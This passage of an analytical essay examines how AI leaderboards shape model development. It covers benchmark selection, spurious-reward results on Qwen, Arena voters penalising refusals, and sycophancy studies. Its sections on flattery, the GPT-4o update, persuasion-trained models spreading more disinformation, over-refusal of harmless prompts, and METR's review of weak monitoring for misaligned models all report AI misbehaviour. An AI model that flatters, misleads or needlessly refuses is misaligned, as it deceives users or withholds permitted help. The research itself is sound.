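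An experiment can show more directly how shared information affects a search. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest with 733 participants on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. The task was to write an algorithm for a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of similar skill. In one group, everyone could immediately inspect and reuse every submitted solution. In another, solutions stayed secret until the end. A third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. Within each group, prizes depended on how a participant's solution ranked.

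Openness led to better solutions at lower cost, but participants tried fewer approaches. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogs trials of this kind, performance in the open group rose smoothly and clustered near the best result. Secrecy attracted more participants and more effort. Participants working in secret explored a wider variety of methods, but much of their effort went into approaches that turned out to be inferior.

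Losing variety was therefore not obviously harmful in this contest, because most of the abandoned approaches were worse. It would matter more if nobody had yet made the best method work. The Innovation Growth Lab similarly concludes that sharing early is probably more useful once an effective solution exists, and that secrecy may be better before then.

Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that openness will always produce better solutions. They tested each policy on only one group because they needed large groups to see how a whole population of problem solvers behaved. They therefore had no second open group to check whether one brilliant early entry had set the direction of the first. The results from the mixed group did support the main comparison, though.

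Contestants in the open group could read the leading solution and build on it, but leaderboards usually provide less information. A rival can learn from an Arena rating that a model is good, but not how its builder trained it. The experiment is a closer match for models that anyone can download, especially if their builders also publish the training methods, because people can then see which work ranks highest and copy it.

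### Which tests builders put on display

Model builders' announcements suggest that they agree less than one might expect about which rankings to aim at, although the argument about optimization depends on their aiming at the same ones. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading builders released in 2025.

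The analyzed releases included 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, problems from the 2025 AIME, a US high-school math competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

Builders also switched to new benchmarks quickly. Almost 72% of the benchmarks were no more than three years old, and 28% dated from 2025. Over the year, builders put less emphasis in their announcements on math, coding and general knowledge, and more on tests in which a model plans a task or uses software tools. The data cover only one year, so they can't show whether builders were switching faster than before.

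The variety of benchmark names exaggerates the variety of skills tested, so developers who cite different benchmarks may still be working on much the same abilities. By the researchers' classification, 10 of the 15 most popular benchmarks test math, at least in part. The five leading benchmarks for general knowledge and reasoning lean heavily toward science and engineering.

Part of the variety comes from builders choosing tests that suit them. In 36 cases, a builder reported its model's score on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created, and more than half of those benchmarks dated from 2025. Builders also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it as a measure of coding. Others offered it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI put it under "cost-efficient intelligence".

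An announcement shows what a company wants customers to notice, which may differ from what it trained for. A developer could spend months preparing a model for AIME, get a poor score, and never mention it. Baack and colleagues therefore provide better evidence about marketing than about training. They do show that independent rankings are useful, because outsiders can't compare two models whose makers report different tests.

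A popular benchmark can stay in use after people find serious faults in it. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the report. A company that dropped the test would have lost an easy comparison with its rivals, so every company had a reason to keep using it even if all of them knew of the errors.

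### How one family of models misled researchers

Researchers can also come to depend on the same model, which can make their results misleading even if the model is excellent. An example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of post-training in which a program checks a model's answers to problems and the training rewards the correct ones. By 2025, many researchers were testing new versions of this method mainly or only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model from Alibaba.

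Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained that model with rewards that contained no useful information. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

The same tricks mostly failed on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and sometimes lowered their scores. Shao and colleagues also tried two recently published training methods that use little or no information about the right answers. Both worked well on Qwen but often didn't improve other model families.

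One reason may be that Qwen already solved many problems by writing out Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code, compared with 28.0% when it didn't. Training increased the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, whatever the reward. A researcher who tried a new reward only on this model could easily have credited the reward with a gain that almost any training would have produced.

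Researchers still dispute the explanation. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model and can strengthen whatever it already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen retrieve memorized answers. There is some support for this in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, which reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each one, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review also cites work that found gains from random rewards in other model families, so the problem may not be limited to Qwen.

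The results were more sensible on the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The reported gains may also be too large. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized several papers on this kind of training, including this one, for comparing trained models with starting scores that were too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the two competing starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher figure is right and the final scores stand, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct ones about 14, roughly twice as much. A 6.5-point gain from random rewards would still be odd.

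If ten papers all test their methods on Qwen, the same quirk can affect all of their results, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Shao and colleagues recommend checking results on other model families. Comparing a proposed reward with a random one would be another simple safeguard.

Relying on one model also had advantages. Researchers could compare their results directly, and once Shao and colleagues found the problem, everyone knew which experiments to recheck. If each team had used a different model, fewer papers would have shared the flaw, but the flaw might have been harder to recognize.

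### Did rankings make Qwen the default?

Shao and colleagues say that Qwen became the "de facto choice" because anyone could download it and it performed well on reasoning tasks. Nobody traced how researchers chose it, so it is unclear whether they learned of its good scores from a leaderboard or from Alibaba's own reports, other papers or colleagues.

Researchers also had reasons to choose Qwen that don't depend on its rank. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is small enough for a university laboratory to train. Once earlier papers have used it, researchers need to use the same model for a fair comparison. This need for comparison resembles the lock-in that Arthur described more than an information cascade. The Waterloo interviews suggested that the pressure to compare varies by field.

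The results themselves may have added to Qwen's popularity. If nearly every training method seems to work on Qwen and few work on Llama, people who use Qwen will have more successes to publish. Others will read those papers and start with Qwen too. This could happen without a leaderboard, and without anyone knowingly picking an easy model.

Researchers could check whether rankings drove the choice of base model by recording which model each paper used and when the work began. If they did, new projects should have moved to other models soon after those models overtook Qwen. If projects kept using Qwen2.5-Math for comparison with earlier work, its rank at that point mattered little, although a high rank might still have helped it become established.

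## What happens to safety properties that rankings leave out

Developers that work harder on what rankings measure may neglect safety, but whether they do depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 for employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. For example, teachers paid for test scores will spend more time on what the test covers. They will spend less time teaching children to think clearly if the two compete for time, but perhaps more if clear thinking also helps with the test.

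Suppose a model builder puts effort x into ranked traits and y into safety. A high rank is worth a per unit of x. Customers, the law and the builder's own concern make safety worth b per unit of y. Let the total cost of effort be x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy, where k shows how much work on one task raises the cost of the other. If the builder works on both, its best choice of safety effort is:

$$y = \frac{b - ka}{1 - k^2}$$

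The table shows what happens when b is 1 and the reward for rank rises by half.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Safety effort when a = 1 | Safety effort when a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| They support each other (k = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Some safety properties also affect a model's rank directly. Refusing a dangerous request usually loses votes, so a developer has a reason to train refusals away even if it has enough staff to work on both safety and rank. Truthful answers often raise a model's score, while publishing a list of its risks has no effect on it.

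### Refusals lose votes

Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* to find out how voters treat refusals. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier distinguished ethical refusals, where a model declines because a request seems harmful or improper, from technical refusals, where it can't do the task (for example, because it can't look up today's gold price).

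| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Does the task but adds an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, while answers with an ethical warning won 27% of the time.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many Arena points a model loses by refusing. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer has a win rate of 51.5% and an ethical refusal 28.5%. About 2.7% of the answers were ethical refusals, and a model that refused at that rate would score about 4 points below an otherwise identical model that never refused. A model that refused 10% of prompts would score about 16 points below. Pasch's regression, which accounts for how the opponent answered, implies losses of about 6 and 24 points. Neighboring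 models in the ranking are about three points apart, so the 2.7% rate would lower a model by one or two places and the 10% rate by five to eight.

Voters often had good reason to object. OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and many of those unflagged prompts were harmless, such as requests for jokes or for help cheating in a video game. A developer that stops its model from refusing these has improved it. But voters were only slightly more forgiving when the filter did flag the prompt. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of votes and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged prompts. A developer that cared only about votes would therefore remove justified refusals along with needless ones, and nobody could tell from its higher rating which it had removed.

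People's judgments also seem to depend more on how a model responds than on what the user intended. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether participants considered the response ethically appropriate, compared with 0.04% for the user's intent. Participants reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial help.

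Pasch found that ethical refusals won more often when they were longer and engaged with the prompt. An increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher win rate. Some of that may reflect voters' general preference for long answers, but explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative is also more useful than a stock apology. These results suggest that developers can keep a refusal and lose fewer votes by wording it better.

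Builders can lose customers when their models refuse prompts, even without a leaderboard. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. He studied 15 models in two large collections of real conversations. In 7 of the 13 cases he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Someone who abandons a conversation may return later, so this doesn't show how many customers a builder loses, but it suggests that builders would have some reason to reduce refusals even if Arena closed.

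A leaderboard with AI judges might penalize refusals less than one with human judges. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. However, developers would then have a reason to train for the AI judges' preferences, which could mean training models to refuse too much.

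### Flattery and admitting doubt

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user who needs correcting. To measure whether voters reward it, researchers have to separate it from ordinary agreement, since a model should agree with users who are right.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared the agreeableness of answers in 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons where the user had made a claim. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases, equally agreeable in 51.8% and less agreeable in 19.8%. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, call this effect weak. Much of it was also harmless, because voters favored agreement when the user had made a correct factual claim.

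The worrying result is that when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as insisting that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 overall. The gap was also larger when more was at stake for the user. But in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from people in five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims, by 2.3 points. The preference for flattery on Arena may therefore depend on who votes and what they are asked to do. It may also partly reflect which models happened to be agreeable, because the two answers usually came from different models.

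Experiments can avoid that problem by changing only how a model behaves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

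Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a different pattern in everyday tasks. They tested GPT-5.4-mini as it was and with instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

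About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the four models. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary model, and the quality of their finished emails didn't differ significantly.

If this result carries over to leaderboards, a developer would lose approval by making its model franker and gain nothing by making it more flattering. Rankings would then tend to preserve the current level of sycophancy instead of raising it. Each study had only about 50 users per version, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

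Voters also seem to dislike admissions of doubt. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to label the traits of answers in 10,000 Arena conversations. They scored each trait from −1 to 1, based on how strongly votes favored it and how often it distinguished two answers. Factual correctness scored 0.11 and confidence 0.10, while refusing to answer and admitting limits or uncertainty each scored −0.05. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

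Voters reward correct answers only when they can recognize them, and people often ask about things they don't know. A developer trying to win votes therefore has a reason to make its model guess rather than decline to answer. Artificial Analysis creates the opposite incentive because its AA-Omniscience benchmark takes made-up answers into account. A developer that wants to do well on both rankings can't simply train its model to sound sure of everything.

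Findeis and colleagues also compared the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. The one Meta entered on Arena had a very different style from the downloadable one, but it scored −0.03 for admitting limits or uncertainty, meaning it did so only slightly less. Heavy tuning for voters evidently doesn't have to change every trait they respond to. The measure could still miss a rare but serious change, such as false confidence about drug doses, because few of the prompts would reveal it.

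### Models trained to win an audience

These studies show what people prefer, but not whether training on their preferences makes a model less safe. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

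A separate AI model then checked the two models' messages for five kinds of harm, which increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. In the second version of the training, the share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while its posts won 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained model. The exception was Llama, whose disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though its posts also became more popular.

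Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by 14%, but only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its gains were not limited to the simulated audience.

In the sales task, Qwen became less honest after the simpler training but no more persuasive. It won 50.08% of contests with its untrained version, which is effectively a tie, while the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. This doesn't fit the idea that a model wins by misleading people. The training itself may have made the model less faithful to the facts, whatever the audience wanted. Researchers could test this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches and checking whether it also becomes less honest.

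The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial individually but may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

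OpenAI trained GPT‑4o on its own customers' reactions rather than on a leaderboard, but the case is still relevant because a thumbs-up resembles an Arena vote. Both record whether somebody liked an answer at the time, not whether the advice worked out a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

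Closing public leaderboards would not stop developers from rewarding flattery, because private tests also measure what people like. OpenAI, for example, compares new models by showing them to small groups of users. A public ranking adds pressure because competitors, customers and investors can see the result. But Arena releases some of its votes, so outsiders can check whether voters reward flattery, which they can't do with a company's private data.

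### Risks that nobody writes down

Warning people about a model's biases or limits neither raises nor lowers its ranking. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face. The site's standard documentation has a section for risks, but only 2.2% of the models came with any real information about risks, while 15.9% came with some form of evaluation.

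In a closer analysis of 7,092 models whose builders had released their training data and other details, builders who reported an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, testing a model and documenting its risks seem to support each other. Someone who has tested a model knows more about its failures, and people who write up test results may also be more inclined to write up risks.

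Competing for accuracy seems to work differently, with builders of more accurate models less likely to document risks. Chakraborti and colleagues also studied 789 models from the first edition of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024. Of these, 8.7% had risk documentation, slightly more than the 7.9% in the larger group, so merely taking part didn't go with less openness. But an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy went with 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks. That would reduce an 8.7% chance of including risk information to about 4.3%.

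The comparison accounts for team size, model size, popularity and the number of attempts on the leaderboard, but it can't show that competition caused the difference. Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from someone else's, so a hobbyist who makes a small change to an excellent model could get a high score and assume that the original documentation was enough. A better test would follow the same builders over time and check whether they wrote less about risks after they started competing.

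Large laboratories also publish safety results less consistently than capability results. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported in 2025 that standardized safety evaluations were still rare among major developers. Customers may assume that a developer did badly on a popular math test if it leaves out the result, but they won't assume the same about missing safety results if most of its rivals publish no comparable ones.

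### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some properties that people count as safety improve a model's rank. One of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common myths. AutomationBench-AA rewards models for not causing damage. In these cases, developers don't have to choose between rank and safety, as long as the tests measure what they are meant to.

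A high score on a safety test may show only that a model is more capable. In a 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely it correlated with their scores on safety tests. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including TruthfulQA, but not for others, such as measures of social bias.

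Suppose model B scores 70 on a truthfulness test and model A scores 60. B is also 15 points ahead in general capability, and among earlier models each extra point of capability came with 0.8 points on the truthfulness test. On that trend, B should lead by 12 points on truthfulness, but it leads by only 10. If B's developer advertises that lead as the result of its safety work, it is probably taking credit for a gain that would have happened anyway.

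But someone choosing between the models should still prefer B if they need truthfulness. A correct answer about a medicine is equally useful whether it came from general training or a special safety program. The adjustment is more helpful for deciding what research to fund, because it suggests which problems may go away as models improve and which won't. It is also based on data from past models, and the relationship could change if developers started training for the truthfulness test.

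Greater capability can also raise some risks while lowering others. Improving a model's performance in biology reduces its mistakes when a student asks about viruses, but it could also make the model more useful to somebody who wants to spread a virus. A ranking based only on correct answers would count both changes as improvements.

### When everyone's model fails together

Even a ranking that measured each model's safety accurately would miss the risk that many adopters fail the same person. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject 10% of good job applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the companies use the same model in the same way, they reject the same people, so the chance rises to 10% even though no company makes more mistakes.

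Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that the companies can lose out too. In their model, firms hire in turn from the same pool, and each uses either a shared algorithm or its own evaluation. The algorithm may be more accurate than any one firm's judgment, so each firm does best by adopting it. But once they all have, a firm that hires second has no new information about the remaining candidates. Together, the firms can then make worse hires than if each had used its own less accurate method. Later choosers lose out in a similar way in an information cascade, although here nobody needs to see what the others chose.

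Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure shared failure in 2022. They divide the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate one would expect if the failures were independent. Where F_i means that system i fails that person, the ratio is:

$$H = \frac{P(F_1 \text{ and } F_2 \text{ and} \ldots F_n)}{P(F_1)\times P(F_2)\times \cdots \times P(F_n)}$$

If three companies use the same model and it fails 10% of people, all three fail that same 10%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail only 0.1% of people, so sharing the model makes failure by all three 100 times as common. In experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Building them on the same base model had mixed effects, so shared components don't always lead to shared failures.

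Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in 2025. On one leaderboard's data, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Arena's records show that different developers' models have kept different strengths across broad categories, but they can still fail on the same questions.

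An adopter that takes its main model and its backup from the top of a ranking may therefore be choosing two models that fail together. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the backup is right in 90% of the cases where the main model is wrong. If the backup shares half of the main model's errors, it is right in only 50% of those cases. A lower-ranked model that was wrong 15% of the time, but independently of the main model, would be a better backup because it would be right in 85% of them.

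For each model, leaderboards based on tests could list which other models most often succeed where it fails. This would require no new tests, because the leaderboards already have each model's answer to each question. The lists would give adopters a reason to look beyond the top few places.

### Rankings of safety

If developers respond to what rankings measure, one remedy is to rank safety. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, grades each model from "Poor" to "Excellent" on its responses to thousands of hazardous prompts. Stanford's HELM Safety combines several existing tests into a leaderboard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has experts grade companies on their policies and practices as well as their models. In the institute's July 2025 index, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

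There is little evidence that these ratings change what adopters buy. Amsterdam's city staff, for instance, expected to put raw scores ahead of the city's other values. A safety grade might work better as a minimum requirement. A hospital could exclude every model below a certain grade and then choose among the rest on quality.

It is easier to see how a safety ranking would affect builders, since no company wants to come last. But the ranking can also cause herding. If every builder prepares for the same twelve kinds of hazardous prompt, they may all neglect other kinds. AILuminate keeps some of its prompts secret, which makes it harder for builders to train on the exact questions, but they can still train on the general type. Its broad grades give builders less reason to compete over differences too small to matter. However, a builder near the boundary between two grades still gains a lot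 from a small improvement, and Chen and colleagues found that such jumps in reward encourage tuning.

The simplest way to do well on hazardous prompts is to refuse too much, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. HELM Safety therefore also tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Without this test, a developer could reduce a model's refusals for Arena and increase them for a safety ranking, and neither score would show whether the model was refusing the right requests.

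Even refusals are hard to count accurately. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates put leading models in the wrong order on biological research prompts. When the researchers checked their method with a panel of three AI judges, one judge labeled 58.1% of the answers it judged as containing no response, although many of those were long and technical. Most of the refusals from Anthropic's models came from a filter in the company's service and never reached the judges. A ranking based on the service would count the filter's refusals as the model's, which is useful to the service's customers but is a weaker measure of how the model itself behaves.

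### What a safety score can't tell you

Some researchers worry most about risks that no existing test measures well, such as whether a model would work against its builder if it had the chance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own reports on such risks. These reviews are long written arguments that can change. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to revise the public version roughly as the updated review anticipated.

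In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with aims their builder didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

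A safety leaderboard might give each model a single rating, such as "low risk". A model with strong safeguards could get the same rating as one too weak to do much harm, but the weak model would become more dangerous with each improvement in capability. Readers would need to know why the risk was low to predict whether it would stay low.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A leaderboard that tested the finished model from outside would not have had access to those examples. A table could at least list, next to each safety grade, who did the review, what they were allowed to see and how confident they were, though this would make it harder to sort and probably less tempting to quote.

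### Buyers and legal duties

Rankings are only one influence on builders. In the model at the start of this section, raising the reward for rank from 1 to 1.5 cut safety effort from 0.67 to 0.33 when work on rank and work on safety competed. Raising the reward for safety from 1 to 1.25 would restore that effort, so builders can keep working on safety even if a high rank remains more profitable.

Some of that reward comes from customers. The executives in Wang, Kahl and Xu's survey gave trust as one reason for preferring established suppliers, and a bank whose chatbot gives customers illegal advice will probably switch to another model. But buyers mostly have reason to care about harms that affect them. A bank loses little if the same model helps a stranger write a convincing scam, so customer demand is likely to protect reliability better than public safety.

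Legal duties can cover harms to outsiders. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act strongly endorses the kind of documentation they looked for on Hugging Face, but that lawmakers have largely exempted open-source AI from strict reporting standards. Companies on the Open LLM Leaderboard were also less likely than other builders to document risks, so commercial builders don't seem to document them unprompted.

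Measurement is also a problem for legal duties. A regulator can easily check whether a company has published a safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good. If fines depend only on publication, companies may put their effort into the document rather than into safety. METR's review shows that judging the substance takes a lot of work, and METR was still unsure afterward.

A rule requiring every model to refuse the same requests would address the lost votes more directly, because no developer could then gain on its rivals by answering. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect competition. It found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which left risky prompts to lower-quality open models. The results suggest, however, that uniform rules could deprive open models of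 this demand and concentrate the market in proprietary ones. More adopters would then depend on the same few models and be exposed to the same mistakes.
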